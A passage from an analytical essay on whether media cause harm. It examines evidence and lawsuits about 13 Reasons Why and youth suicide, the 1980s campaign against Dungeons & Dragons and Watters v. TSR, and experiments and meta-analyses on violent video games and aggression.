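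### Hospital visits by teenage girls

Girls are more likely than boys to attempt suicide but less likely to die by it, so an effect on girls might not show up in the death figures. Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, therefore studied injuries, using a national sample of US emergency departments. In April 2017, girls aged 10 to 19 made an estimated 10,460 visits for self-harm, 1,297 (14 per cent) more than forecast, with an interval from 6.5 to 23 per cent.

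This study deals with several of Romer's objections. Felton removed trends and seasonal patterns by analysing changes from month to month and year to year, and chose the type of model using a separate set of data. The forecast used figures through March, so a rise that had already begun would have raised the forecast too. Felton found no comparable increase among teenage boys, or among men and women aged 40 to 65, who were less likely to watch the series. The excess lasted only through May, whereas a missed upward trend would probably have continued to produce one. Injuries of the kind shown in the series also made up an unusually large share of the visits in April and May.

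This is the best evidence that the series did harm. Another event that affected teenage girls in those two months could still explain the pattern, and the sample of hospitals changed every year. Very few of the visits ended in death, so the result doesn't show how many deaths, if any, the series contributed to.

Some viewers may have benefited. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of 27 articles on the series, found reports of less stigma and more willingness to seek help, but also of worse suicidal thoughts in vulnerable viewers. In a Facebook survey of people who liked the series, 59 per cent of those who had previously had suicidal thoughts said they had fewer after watching, and 16.5 per cent said they had more. People who liked the series are not a representative sample of its audience, but if both reactions are real, they partly cancel out in the national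 figures.

### The 2021 meta-analysis of fiction

Good evidence is much scarcer for fiction than for news reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found only six suitable studies of suicide deaths and six of suicide attempts for their 2021 meta-analysis of fiction.

The meta-analysts judged four of the six studies of deaths to have a serious risk of bias, mostly because these did not allow for long-term trends or other influences. The other two had a moderate risk, and their combined estimate was an 18 per cent rise in deaths, with an interval from 9 to 27 per cent. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada, and two of the meta-analysts had led them. The estimate therefore applies only to that series and is subject to the same dispute about the trend.

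Adding the four weaker studies left the estimate at 18 per cent but widened the interval to between 0 and 40 per cent. As in the research on news reports, some null results appeared to have gone unpublished. For suicide attempts, the two better studies gave a rise of 33 per cent, but the interval ran from a fall of 16 per cent to a rise of 109 per cent. The older dramas included stories of death, survival and rescue, so their effects may have differed. The evidence is reason to worry about stories like 13 Reasons Why, but it does not show that fiction about suicide is generally harmful.

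### Estate of B.H. v. Netflix

The plaintiffs were the father and two brothers of a 15-year-old girl who watched the series in April 2017 and later died by suicide. They sued in a California state court in April 2021 and also sought to represent other families. They said Netflix had failed to warn viewers even though experts had warned the company about the danger to children. According to *Class Action Alleges Netflix Released '13 Reasons Why' Despite Being Warned*, their complaint also accused Netflix of using "sophisticated, targeted recommendation algorithms" to manipulate viewers into watching, without adjusting the algorithms to avoid vulnerable children. The family was trying to hold Netflix liable for recommendations that adapted to viewers, although the shows themselves were fixed.

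The complaint cited the 28.9 per cent rise in youth suicides. If the series caused a rise of that size, it accounted for 22 per cent (0.289/1.289) of the deaths in April, but a civil claimant needs more than 50 per cent. The separate estimate for girls was lower and not significant. These figures are averages over all young people, including those who never watched. Suppose that a quarter of young people watched, that these viewers would otherwise have had an average risk, and that all the extra deaths were among them. Their risk would then have risen by 116 per cent, and the series would account for 54 per cent of their deaths. If half watched, it would account for 37 per cent. Whether the national rise supports a claim could therefore depend on how many young people watched, and those figures are missing.

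The family would also have needed evidence that the recommendations made a difference. The series attracted more than 11 million tweets within three weeks, and many teenagers would have found it without prompting from Netflix.

In January 2022 a federal district judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the lawsuit. She held that the father had sued too late and that the brothers had no right to sue. She also granted Netflix's motion under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets courts dismiss certain suits over protected speech early. As the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022), the court treated creating a television series as an exercise of free speech and youth suicide as a matter of public interest.

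*No Liability for Netflix Over Teenage Suicides*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's answer to the argument about targeting. Strict product liability does not cover the content of books or films, and the judge found that the claim was about content: "Without the content, there would be no claim." She also found that Netflix had no duty of care. California courts impose one only when suicide is highly foreseeable, and they are reluctant to impose one for artistic works. The family argued that Netflix had a special relationship with its viewers, like that between a university and its students. The judge replied that a university has far more control over its students than the alleged targeting gave Netflix over viewers.

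On the family's account, the claim depended on both the content and the recommendation, and Netflix chose its recommendations for each viewer. The better argument for Netflix is that people must be free to promote lawful works as well as to make them. Volokh, who later helped write a brief supporting Netflix, adds that almost any work seen by millions carries some risk that a few viewers will react badly. That argument is strong for a distributor that knows nothing about individual viewers, but weaker for a company that promotes the series to a child it has reason to think is at risk. No court established whether Netflix had information suggesting this girl was at risk, or whether it recommended the series to her at all.

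In February 2024 the Ninth Circuit, in *The Estate of Isabella "Bella" Herndon v. Netflix, Inc.* (2024), upheld the dismissal on procedural grounds. The father had two years to sue but took about four. He argued that the two-year period should not have started until his daughter would have turned 18, but the court held that California's extension for minors did not apply after her death. The brothers could not sue for wrongful death because their father was alive. The court did not rule on free speech, duty of care, product liability or recommendations, and its decision is non-precedential.

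On 24 February 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court vacated that decision in *The Estate of Isabella "Bella" Herndon, et al. v. Netflix, Inc.* and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of a new ruling on when federal courts lose jurisdiction. Netflix had moved the suit from state to federal court, and the family had narrowed it to try to get it sent back. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) held in another case that federal jurisdiction can end when plaintiffs drop all their class claims. The Netflix plaintiffs were still seeking to represent a class when they appealed, so they may not benefit from that ruling. If the federal courts never had the power to decide their case, the district court's ruling would no longer stand either.

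One trial judge has held that recommending a series to vulnerable viewers creates no liability separate from its content, and no appeal court has ruled on that view in this case. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* reports that the Ninth Circuit has since noted, in a dispute over California's restrictions on "addictive feeds", that the Supreme Court left open which algorithmic feeds count as expression.

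## The campaign against Dungeons and Dragons and the Watters lawsuit

Unlike viewers of *13 Reasons Why*, who all saw the same story, players of Dungeons & Dragons, which the American company TSR began publishing in 1974, make up their own. Each player creates a character in an imaginary medieval world and rolls three dice for each of six qualities: strength, intelligence, wisdom, constitution, dexterity and charisma. One player, the Dungeon Master, sets the scene and plays all the characters that the others don't (Lorenz et al., 2022). Everyone stays at the table, so a player who wants to hit a monster with a sword says so and rolls the dice, and the total determines whether the blow lands.

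*Demons & Devils* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the scare, reports that a series of linked adventures can last from a couple of months to several years, and that players often keep the same character throughout. Critics thought that a young player who spent so long as someone else might no longer be able to tell the character's life from their own. Some religious critics also believed the game taught real witchcraft, although its magic rules came largely from the novels of the fantasy writer Jack Vance.

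### A missing student and a mother's campaign

On 15 August 1979 James Dallas Egbert III, a 16-year-old computer science student, disappeared from Michigan State University. Hately writes in *The Disappearance of James Dallas Egbert III (Part I)* that his family called in a private detective, William Dear, a week later. Dear suggested at press conferences that Egbert had got lost in the steam tunnels under the campus while playing Dungeons & Dragons. The *New York Times* reported that he had vanished while playing a "bizarre intellectual game", according to *The Most Dangerous Game* (Chu, 2024).

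Egbert turned up in Louisiana about a month later and died by suicide the following year. Cardwell (1994) points out in *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games* that Dear's own book gives little support to the theory about the game. Neither Dear's team nor the campus police found any game materials in Egbert's room, and they couldn't find anyone at the university who had played with him. But he subscribed to the game's magazine and had registered for a convention, so he had probably played at some point. Dear's book also describes epilepsy, drug use and heavy pressure from home over his marks, and Chu notes that police had found a suicide note in his room.

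Newspapers kept repeating Dear's theory. In 1985, Witt, in the *Chicago Tribune* report *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality*, and O'Connor (1985), in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, both stated as fact that Egbert had been playing a version of the game. By then, a novel and a television film, both called *Mazes and Monsters*, had turned the episode into a story about a player who loses touch with reality. Thomas Radecki, a psychiatrist who campaigned against the game, later quoted a letter from this fictional story as evidence of a real death.

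The campaign's best-known figure was Patricia Pulling, whose 16-year-old son Irving died by suicide in June 1982. She attributed his death to a curse that someone had placed on his character during a game at school. Classmates who were there said this never happened. The family sued the school's principal for $1 million and then, in 1984, sued two teachers, TSR and the game's inventor for $10 million. A Virginia judge dismissed both suits, the second because it stated no valid claim under state law, according to Education Week's *News Updates* (1984). The court therefore never tested whether the game had contributed to Irving's death.

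Pulling founded Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons, or BADD, in 1983. She worked with Radecki, who ran the National Coalition on Television Violence, and in January 1985 the two groups petitioned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising. Their *Press Release from Washington* called the game a major factor in at least nine suicides and murders. It asked for warnings on the covers of the game's books and on a Saturday-morning cartoon based on it. Radecki said he had "no doubt" that the game was causing young men to kill themselves and others.

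The commission passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission because the complaint was about a dangerous product. That agency found the link between the game and the deaths too weak to justify a warning. Cardwell investigated the nine cases and found that one had no name, date or place and another was an accident. In three more, the parents said the game had nothing to do with the death. Three others involved children of BADD members. A parent's opinion is weak evidence in either direction, since parents often don't know what a teenager was thinking, but the petition contained little other evidence.

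The campaign got far more support from the press than from regulators. Cardwell counted 111 stories about role-playing games that the two main American wire services carried between 1979 and 1992. Most of the relevant paragraphs were hostile to the games in 80 of the stories and favourable in only 3. Cardwell belonged to a group that defended the games and classified the stories himself, so the exact split is open to question, but he could have misclassified many stories without changing the overall pattern.

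The CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered the game's alleged link with suicide on 15 September 1985. Ten days later, *Controversial Game Retains Its Backers* (Hooper, 1985) reported that TSR's phones had been ringing constantly and that the company claimed to have had no negative calls. School districts in a handful of states had banned the game by then. In Putnam, Connecticut, a local Christian group wanted the high school to ban it after a 13-year-old player died by suicide. His mother, Martha Cartier, wrote to the local papers that she saw no connection, and that he had also played Uno, Yahtzee and Monopoly. The school board twice refused, but the high school stopped offering the game because no teacher wanted to supervise it and few students seemed interested.

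BADD never got the warning labels it wanted. Wilson compares it with the Parents Music Resource Center, which campaigned in the same years against sexual and violent song lyrics and did get labels put on records. Both groups used television skilfully, but the music campaigners were married to prominent politicians and got a Senate hearing, whereas Pulling was a housewife from Virginia. The strength of the evidence seems to have had little to do with which group got its labels.

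### The game in criminal trials

Lawyers soon tried to use the game as a defence to murder. In a Missouri case, *State v. Molitor* (1987), the defendant wanted an expert to testify that Dungeons & Dragons had desensitised him to violence. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the appeal court agreed, because the defence had not shown that he had become desensitised. In New York, a 15-year-old who had killed a companion gave the police several conflicting accounts. In one of them, he was playing the game and imagining that his job was to exterminate evil. The Sixth Circuit, which mentioned both cases in a footnote to its *Watters* decision, said it had no way of knowing whether that account was true.

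Pulling worked as an expert witness on the game and singled out three trials in a 1989 book. According to *The Pulling Report* (Stackpole, 1990), all three defendants were convicted and sentenced to death or to life without parole. Before his trial, Darren Molitor, the Missouri defendant, wrote an essay about the dangers of the game, which BADD circulated for years. He later told Stackpole that he might have gone "a little overboard" and no longer thought the game was dangerous for everyone, but still thought it could be harmful in some circumstances.

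Michael Stackpole designed role-playing games for a living, so he had an interest in defending them, but much of his criticism can be checked against the campaign's own documents. Pulling had estimated that 8 per cent of people in the Richmond area of Virginia were involved in Satanic worship. She got this figure by adding 4 per cent of teenagers to 4 per cent of adults, which is still 4 per cent of the two groups combined. When a reporter pointed this out, she replied that 8 per cent was probably conservative.

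Stackpole also compared BADD's reprints of newspaper articles with the originals. The reprint of a *Washington Post* article about Irving Pulling left out the last 6 of the original's 20 column inches, in which a classmate said that Irving had a lot of problems unconnected with the game. In another reprint, someone rearranged the final page so that the article ended with a police chief blaming role-playing games. The original ended with the dead boy's mother saying she wanted answers.

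The questionnaire that Pulling gave police officers for interviewing players was more worrying. It listed the kinds of character a suspect would have and gave 3 to 18 as the range of scores for each quality. This was correct for Dungeons & Dragons but not for many of the roughly 300 other role-playing games then on sale. Pulling also told officers that people involved in Satanism would lie to protect one another. A teenager who played a different game and answered truthfully could therefore seem to be lying to hide something.

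### How many players would have died anyway

The campaign's basic evidence was a list of young people who had played the game and then died or killed someone. To judge that evidence, we need the base rate of suicide among people the players' age.

TSR's spokesman, Dieter Sturm, told Witt in January 1985 that nearly 4 million people played the game, most of them aged 10 to 24. Pulling used the same figure in her book. Stackpole (1989), in *Game Hysteria and the Truth*, multiplied it by the suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24, which he put at 11.7 to 12.8 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, 468 to 512 suicides would be expected among players each year, or at least nine every week. The National Coalition on Television Violence's *Dungeons & Dragons Game Linked to 9 Suicides and Murders* listed nine suicides in the six years from 1979 to 1984.

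By 1987 Pulling's list had grown to 125 deaths. About half were murders, which leaves roughly 62 suicides over some eight years.

Stackpole's estimate of the expected deaths is probably too high. Many players were under 15, and suicide is much rarer at that age. The number of players is also uncertain, since it came from a company with an incentive to overstate it. TSR's sales records, which the Sixth Circuit later cited, showed more than a million copies sold, and groups of friends often shared one. On the other hand, most players were male, and boys die by suicide more often than girls. The table uses some more cautious assumptions.

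| Assumption | Players at average risk | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 million players have the average risk for ages 15 to 24 | 4,000,000 | 468 to 512 |
| Half of them are under 15 and have almost no risk | 2,000,000 | 234 to 256 |
| There are only a million players | 1,000,000 | 117 to 128 |
| There are only a million players, and half have almost no risk | 500,000 | 59 to 64 |

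Even in the last row, about as many players would die by suicide in one year as the campaign had found in eight. Finding 62 players who died by suicide is therefore no evidence against the game. Sturm pointed out that young people who died might also have played football.

The calculation doesn't show that the game was safe, though, and some of the game's defenders overstated their case. Stackpole thought the statistics suggested "quite the opposite" of what the campaigners claimed. Cardwell calculated an expected figure of at least 1,060 suicides a year among players, apparently by assuming that a fifth of all young people played. He compared this with the 64 suicides that Radecki was claiming by 1993 and said that, if anything, the figures suggested that the game protected players. He then sensibly added that the game neither caused suicides nor prevented them.

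This comparison fails because nobody had counted the suicides among players. The campaign's list contained only the deaths that its members had heard about and had connected with the game. They would never have heard of most young people who died, and in many cases nobody would have recorded whether the person played. At Stackpole's figures, a 10 per cent increase in players' risk would mean around 50 additional deaths a year, but the list could have looked the same whether the game caused those deaths or saved 50 lives a year.

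If the campaigners were instead right that the game caused every suicide on the list, it would have added about 8 deaths a year to the roughly 480 that would have happened anyway, an increase of less than 2 per cent. No study of the time could have detected so small a change. A family that knew only that their child had played and had died would have had a less than 2 per cent chance of being right to blame the game.

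### What studies of players could and could not find

Defenders of the game pointed to several surveys that found no problem, but most of these were nearly as uninformative as the campaign's list. A parents' association for gifted children, which supported the game, told Hooper that 82 per cent of its 3,900 members had answered a survey and that none had had any trouble with it. If each of those roughly 3,200 families had one child with the average suicide risk for ages 15 to 24, we would expect about one suicide among those children every two and a half years, so finding none is very weak evidence that the game was safe.

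Stackpole also cites a study of more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide, none of whom gave a role-playing game as a reason. People who attempt suicide may not know everything that contributed to it, so their explanations can't settle whether the game played a part. It would have been more useful to know how many of the adolescents played. If one young American in 15 was a player, about 47 of the 700 should have been players even if the game was harmless. A much higher number would have been a reason for concern, and a much lower one would have been reassuring.

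The evidence from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, is weaker than Wilson suggests. Wilson describes a CDC study as indicating that suicide was no more common among teenagers who played Dungeons and Dragons. Stackpole wrote only that nothing in a CDC report on teenage suicide indicated that it was more common among players, which would be true even if the report never looked at the game.

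A very small study, *Alienation and the Game Dungeons and Dragons* (DeRenard and Kline, 1990), compared questionnaire answers from 35 active players and 35 non-players. Fewer players than non-players reported feeling that life was meaningless, but more felt estranged from the surrounding culture. The groups did not differ on other kinds of alienation. Among the players, those who played more often and spent more money on the game felt more alienated.

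That last result is the closest these studies come to supporting the critics. It could equally have arisen because lonely teenagers took up the game for company. DeRenard and Kline questioned everyone only once, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

In *Relationship of Role-Playing Games to Self-Reported Criminal Behaviour*, Abyeta and Forest (1991) found hardly any differences in crime or personality between players and non-players, according to a summary in RPG Research's *Psychological Studies on Role-Playing Games*. They also describe an earlier study whose author judged that role-players had healthy psychological profiles and thought the game might have been incidental when a player behaved erratically.

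*Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons* (Carter and Lester, 1998) comes closest to testing the campaign's central charge. It compared 20 men who played the game with undergraduates in general and found no difference in average depression or suicidal thoughts. The players also did not differ in extraversion, neuroticism or psychoticism (a measure of hostility and detachment).

With only twenty people, a difference in average scores would have to be roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is substantial, to have a good chance of being detected. The result makes it unlikely that the typical player was severely depressed, but a modest effect, or a severe effect on one player in a hundred, would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. The group was also too small to measure suicide risk, since 20 young men at average risk would produce about one suicide every 400 years. The studies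 do count against stronger claims, such as Pulling's statement to Witt that nobody plays the game casually, just as nobody takes heroin casually. If that were true, even small samples of regular players should have differed greatly from other people.

Some therapists have since used the game as a treatment. *Dungeons and Dragons* (1994), a case report in a psychotherapy journal, describes an isolated young man who had survived a suicide attempt and had not responded to conventional therapy. He had started playing the game, and his therapist used its events as a safe way for him to talk about feelings he couldn't otherwise express. *The Efficacy of Dungeons & Dragons* (Merrick and colleagues, 2023) reported that depression, stress and anxiety fell and self-esteem rose among participants who played as part of a study. Eighteen of them answered a survey a month later.

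These results need the same caution as the campaign's cases, because one recovery after playing proves no more about the game's effects than one death does. People often volunteer for a wellbeing study when they are feeling low and would have improved anyway. Regular company might also help, whatever the group did together. Merrick and colleagues say only that the game may have potential, which seems about right.

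### Watters v. TSR in the trial court

Johnny Burnett died by suicide in September 1987. He had played Dungeons & Dragons with his friends after school and at weekends for several years. His mother, Sheila Watters, said he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost control of his own will. She sued TSR in Kentucky for distributing the game to "mentally fragile persons" and for failing to warn that players might lose control of their minds. TSR had the case moved to federal court.

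In 1989 the district judge, Johnstone, ruled for TSR on free speech grounds alone. He wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* that the game's booklets had the same protection as books and films, even if their only purpose was to entertain. He reasoned that damages could deter a publisher as effectively as a criminal law, so a court could not hold TSR liable for the game's content. He thought that any library contains books that might move some reader to violence, and that if publishers were liable for what those readers did, the "freaks and misfits of society" would decide what everyone else could read.

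Judge Johnstone then considered whether the game fell into a class of speech that the Constitution does not protect, such as incitement. Those exceptions exist because some words do harm before anyone has time to answer them. Watters said her son came to harm after five years of play. Johnstone thought that left plenty of time for other people to counter the game's influence by talking to him.

Oddly, under this reasoning, a medium gets more legal protection the more gradually it harms someone, even if the eventual harm is just as bad. The reasoning also assumes that somebody close to the player can see that there is something to counter, but Watters had noticed nothing wrong.

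### The appeal

The Sixth Circuit upheld the result in 1990 without deciding the constitutional question. Courts are supposed to decide such questions only when they have to, and the judges thought ordinary Kentucky law was enough to defeat the claim, even though the appeal briefs had discussed only free speech. No Kentucky court had decided a similar case, so the judges had to predict what one would do. They expected it to find no breach of duty, partly because that would let it avoid the constitutional question, so free speech still influenced the decision indirectly.

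The court ruled out strict product liability for words and pictures, so Watters had to show that TSR had been negligent. She argued that the company should have kept the game away from vulnerable players, but this failed because TSR had no practical way to do so. It sold boxes and booklets to strangers through shops, and the only sure way to keep the game from every vulnerable person was not to sell it at all. The judges were confident that Kentucky law would not treat merely putting a parlour game on the market as negligence.

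The claim about warnings depended on whether TSR knew of a danger. The company had asked for judgment without a trial, so Watters had to produce specific evidence for a jury to consider. Her only evidence on this point was one sentence in a sworn statement, in which she said she had since read in newspapers about the game's "dangerous propensities".

TSR knew about the accusations, because its spokesman had been answering them in the press since at least January 1985. But this did not show that TSR knew the game was dangerous, since the evidence behind the accusations was a list of cases that chance could easily explain. Watters might have had a stronger argument in a 1983 manual for beginners, which Witt reports contained half a page of warnings under the heading "Players are not characters!" A lawyer could have argued that TSR would not have printed the warnings unless it knew that some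 players confused the two. TSR could have replied that the reason stated in the manual was that keeping the two apart made for better games. The court's opinion does not mention the manual.

The judges also reasoned that if Johnny's mother could not foresee his death, TSR could not have foreseen it either. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because a manufacturer may know what happens to thousands of customers, while a mother knows only her child. A drug company, for example, can know from its trials that a pill causes a rare fatal reaction that no parent could predict. The argument worked against Watters only because nobody had shown that TSR had such information about its players.

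Another passage shows how little evidence the judges had. They said nothing in the record indicated that the game's materials encouraged suicide "or even mention it". Five years earlier, Witt had reported that characters in the game could put insanity curses on one another, and that suicidal mania was one possible result. Listing an imaginary affliction is very different from encouraging suicide, and the entry probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. But the court was describing the papers the two sides had filed, not the results of an investigation of the game.

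Even if TSR had been careless, Watters would have had to overcome the rule that suicide is a superseding cause. Nobody disputed how Johnny had died, so under Kentucky law the judges, rather than a jury, decided whether the rule applied. They found that none of the exceptions covered the case. The exception for jailers and other custodians did not apply because nobody had known that Johnny was suicidal and he was not in TSR's care. Kentucky also sometimes compensates the families of workers whose injuries lead to a mental disorder and then suicide, but that rule comes from a generous reading of a particular statute and still requires proof that the worker would otherwise have lived.

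Watters said in her complaint that her son had lost control of his will, which pointed towards the remaining exception, for insanity or an irresistible impulse. But she had no psychiatrist's statement to support this, and her own evidence was that he went to school regularly, had a paper round and never caused her any trouble.

If a child seemed well, the death looks unforeseeable and a family in this position cannot use the insanity exception, but if the child was visibly ill, the illness offers an explanation unrelated to the game. Patricia Pulling faced the same dilemma. Stackpole quotes her lawyer telling the Virginia court that the school knew her son was in severe emotional distress, while in public she said his death had taken her entirely by surprise.

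The judges said they had "no way of knowing" whether Johnny would have lived if he had never played Dungeons & Dragons, and they did not find that the game was harmless. The same court later followed *Watters* in *James v. Meow Media*, a case about violent video games. Chatbot makers now cite *Watters* too.

Under a different legal test, equally weak evidence could lead to the opposite result. Sample reports in *Seventh Circuit Upholds Ban on Dungeons & Dragons* that in 2010 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed Wisconsin prisons to ban the game. The ban had followed an anonymous note from a prisoner. Officials feared that players would form something like a gang, though they admitted that this had never happened. Courts give prisons wide discretion over security, so the officials needed only a rational reason to worry.

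### A song and a magazine article

Two other cases from the same years addressed incitement, which the Sixth Circuit had avoided. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son died by suicide. He had been listening to Osbourne's records, one of which included a song about suicide. A California appeal court ruled against the parents because, although the lyrics might express despair, Osbourne had not intended them to make listeners take their lives immediately, and they were not likely to have that effect. The court also held that the death was not foreseeable enough for the defendants to owe a duty of care.

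The plaintiffs in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* came closer to success. A 14-year-old boy died, apparently by accident, after trying a dangerous practice described in the magazine. The trial judge dismissed the family's claim because it did not allege incitement. The family added that allegation, and a Texas jury awarded damages to the boy's mother and to the friend who had found him. In 1987 the Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict. The article described the practice in detail but included repeated warnings not to try it, and the judges found nothing in it that encouraged readers to do so.

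## Violent video games: what the experiments and crime figures show

Surveys of Dungeons & Dragons players could not show whether the game changed anyone, because the players had chosen it themselves. Video games are easier to study because a researcher can choose which game a student plays. Psychologists have run more than 100 experiments on whether violent games make people more aggressive, and have followed thousands of young players for months or years, but they still disagree about the answer.

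Some of the disagreement comes from the word "aggressive". Psychologists usually define aggression as any behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid it, so an insult or a shove counts. Violence means acts intended to cause serious physical harm. The public alarm was mostly about violence, especially school shootings, but nearly all the research is about aggression.

### Measuring aggression with blasts of noise

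In a typical experiment, the experimenter tells a student that another participant is in the next room, then assigns the student at random to a violent or a non-violent game. Playing times have ranged from 4 minutes to 2 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, according to Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* The student then competes with this supposed opponent to see who reacts faster to a signal, often over 25 rounds. The winner of each round punishes the loser with a blast of noise, and the student chooses how loud it is and usually how long it lasts. There is no opponent, and a computer determines who wins and how much noise the student receives. The experimenter treats louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

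This procedure, the Competitive Reaction Time Task, is based on a 1967 version that used electric shocks. Critics doubt that it measures aggression, since a player might choose a loud blast to deter the opponent or to win. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) reported in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* that, in one experiment they reanalysed, the outcome of the previous round and the noise the opponent had chosen accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the volume participants chose next.

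A bigger problem is that researchers had no agreed way to turn 25 rounds of noise into a score. Some used only the first round, some averaged all of them, and others multiplied volume by duration, or by the square root or logarithm of duration. Elson and colleagues tried 13 published methods on data from 84 people. Half had played a shooting game with a grenade launcher and gory deaths, and the other half had played the same game with a toy gun that fired tennis balls. The table gives some of the p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of game had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

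| Measure of aggression | p-value |
|---|---|
| Number of very loud blasts | below 0.001 |
| Average volume after losing a round | 0.045 |
| Average volume | 0.074 |
| Average of volume times duration | 0.099 |
| Average duration | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 |
| Duration in the first round | 0.959 |

People who had played the violent version also chose very quiet blasts more often. A researcher could therefore have used the same data to report that the violent game made people more aggressive, less aggressive or neither.

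If 13 scores were independent and the game had no effect, the chance that at least one would be significant is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49 per cent. The real scores overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above the nominal 5 per cent. Even an honest researcher can be misled by trying several reasonable scores and believing the clearest one. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents’ aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) reports that by 2019 researchers had scored the task in more than 155 ways across some 125 papers.

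The task has defenders. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that the task's flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses, and *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) found that the link between noise settings and personality traits varied only slightly with the scoring method. That suggests the scores have something in common. But when a game's effect is small, a slight variation may be enough to make a result significant. The obvious remedy is to choose one score before collecting data. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues proposed a standard one in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*.

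Even with a perfect measure of aggression, differences between the games can distort the comparison. A shooting game may be harder, more competitive or more frustrating than the puzzle game, so a difference in aggression might have nothing to do with violence. Hilgard (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, avoided this problem by modifying a single game, *Doom II*. In one version, players killed aliens, which exploded in gore. In the other, the aliens moved in exactly the same way, but they were lost, and players used a device like a remote control to send them home. Each version had an easy and a hard form.

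The participants were 446 male students. Each wrote a short essay on abortion, played a game for 15 minutes, and then received a review, supposedly from another student, that called the essay "the stupidest thing I've ever read". He then chose how long, up to 80 seconds, the reviewer would have to keep a hand in painfully cold water. Neither the violence nor the difficulty of the game made a detectable difference to the time chosen. Students who found the review more unpleasant did tend to choose longer times (r = 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so the measure seems to have picked up real hostility.

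Hilgard had to exclude many participants, including 114, a quarter of the sample, who had guessed that the experiment was about games and aggression. That is worrying because students who know what the researcher expects may act accordingly. With the remaining 275, the experiment had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about r = 0.2, the size earlier research had suggested. But if the true effect were r = 0.06, an experiment of this size would miss it about five times in six.

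### The competing meta-analyses

The estimate of 0.2 came largely from a 2010 meta-analysis by the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues. They pooled experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time, and found that violent games were associated with more aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour in all three types of study. Hilgard recalled on the blog Crystal Prison Zone (2017) that one researcher described the result as "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts.

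In 2015 another psychologist, Christopher Ferguson, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 101 studies of children and adolescents. Where possible, he used results adjusted for other influences on aggression, and he found a correlation of only 0.06.

*Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017) then reanalysed Anderson's data for publication bias, the tendency of null results to go unpublished. Small experiments give erratic estimates, so if journals print only the significant ones, small experiments will appear to show larger effects than big ones. Hilgard and colleagues found this pattern in the experiments, and after they adjusted for it, the estimated effect on aggressive behaviour was very small. The signs of bias were particularly strong among the experiments that Anderson's team had rated best.

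The survey results held up much better than the experimental ones. Across 37 surveys with 29,113 participants, the correlation between playing violent games and aggression stayed at about 0.21. But one-off surveys can't rule out self-selection, so they could not make up for the weakened experimental evidence of causation. In *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) disputed the claim that the case had collapsed.

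Studies that follow the same children over time can partly correct for self-selection by comparing children who were equally aggressive at the start. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants in total. The average age in each study ranged from 9 to 19, and the time between measurements from three months to four years. After adjustment for initial aggression, the standardised coefficient between violent play and later physical aggression was 0.106. With every available control, it was 0.078 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.053 to 0.102). Prescott, Sargent and Hull found no sign of publication bias.

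Two years later, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, reported a coefficient of 0.059 from 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. They too found no publication bias, but they found smaller effects in better studies. They gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as using a standard questionnaire or using official ratings of a game's violence instead of the player's own. In the ten best studies, the coefficient was 0.012 and its interval included zero. The coefficient was 0.114 in studies that cited no research contradicting their hypothesis, compared with 0.032 in the others.

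Drummond and colleagues also suggested why the 2018 meta-analysis found the largest effect among white participants and no significant effect among Hispanic ones. Most of the Hispanic participants came from one Texas city, where researchers had used a well-tested clinical checklist, so the difference between ethnic groups may have been due to the questionnaires used.

Ferguson had conducted several of the studies and was not neutral. His team registered its main analysis in advance, but not its comparison of the ten best studies. A clinical checklist designed to find disturbed children might miss a slight increase in shoving or name-calling. Still, it is hard to see why a real effect would keep shrinking as researchers measure it more carefully. The effect was also slightly smaller over longer periods, when it should have built up.

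### How much would a small effect matter?

A standardised coefficient of 0.078 means that an adolescent who plays violent games one standard deviation more than an otherwise similar adolescent will score, on average, 0.078 of a standard deviation higher on aggression. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) Squaring the coefficient shows that roughly 0.6 per cent of the variation in aggression goes with violent play. Johannes Breuer, a psychologist who worked on the noise-blast reanalysis, told Scientific American that by a common rule of thumb, effects below 0.1 are "considered trivial".

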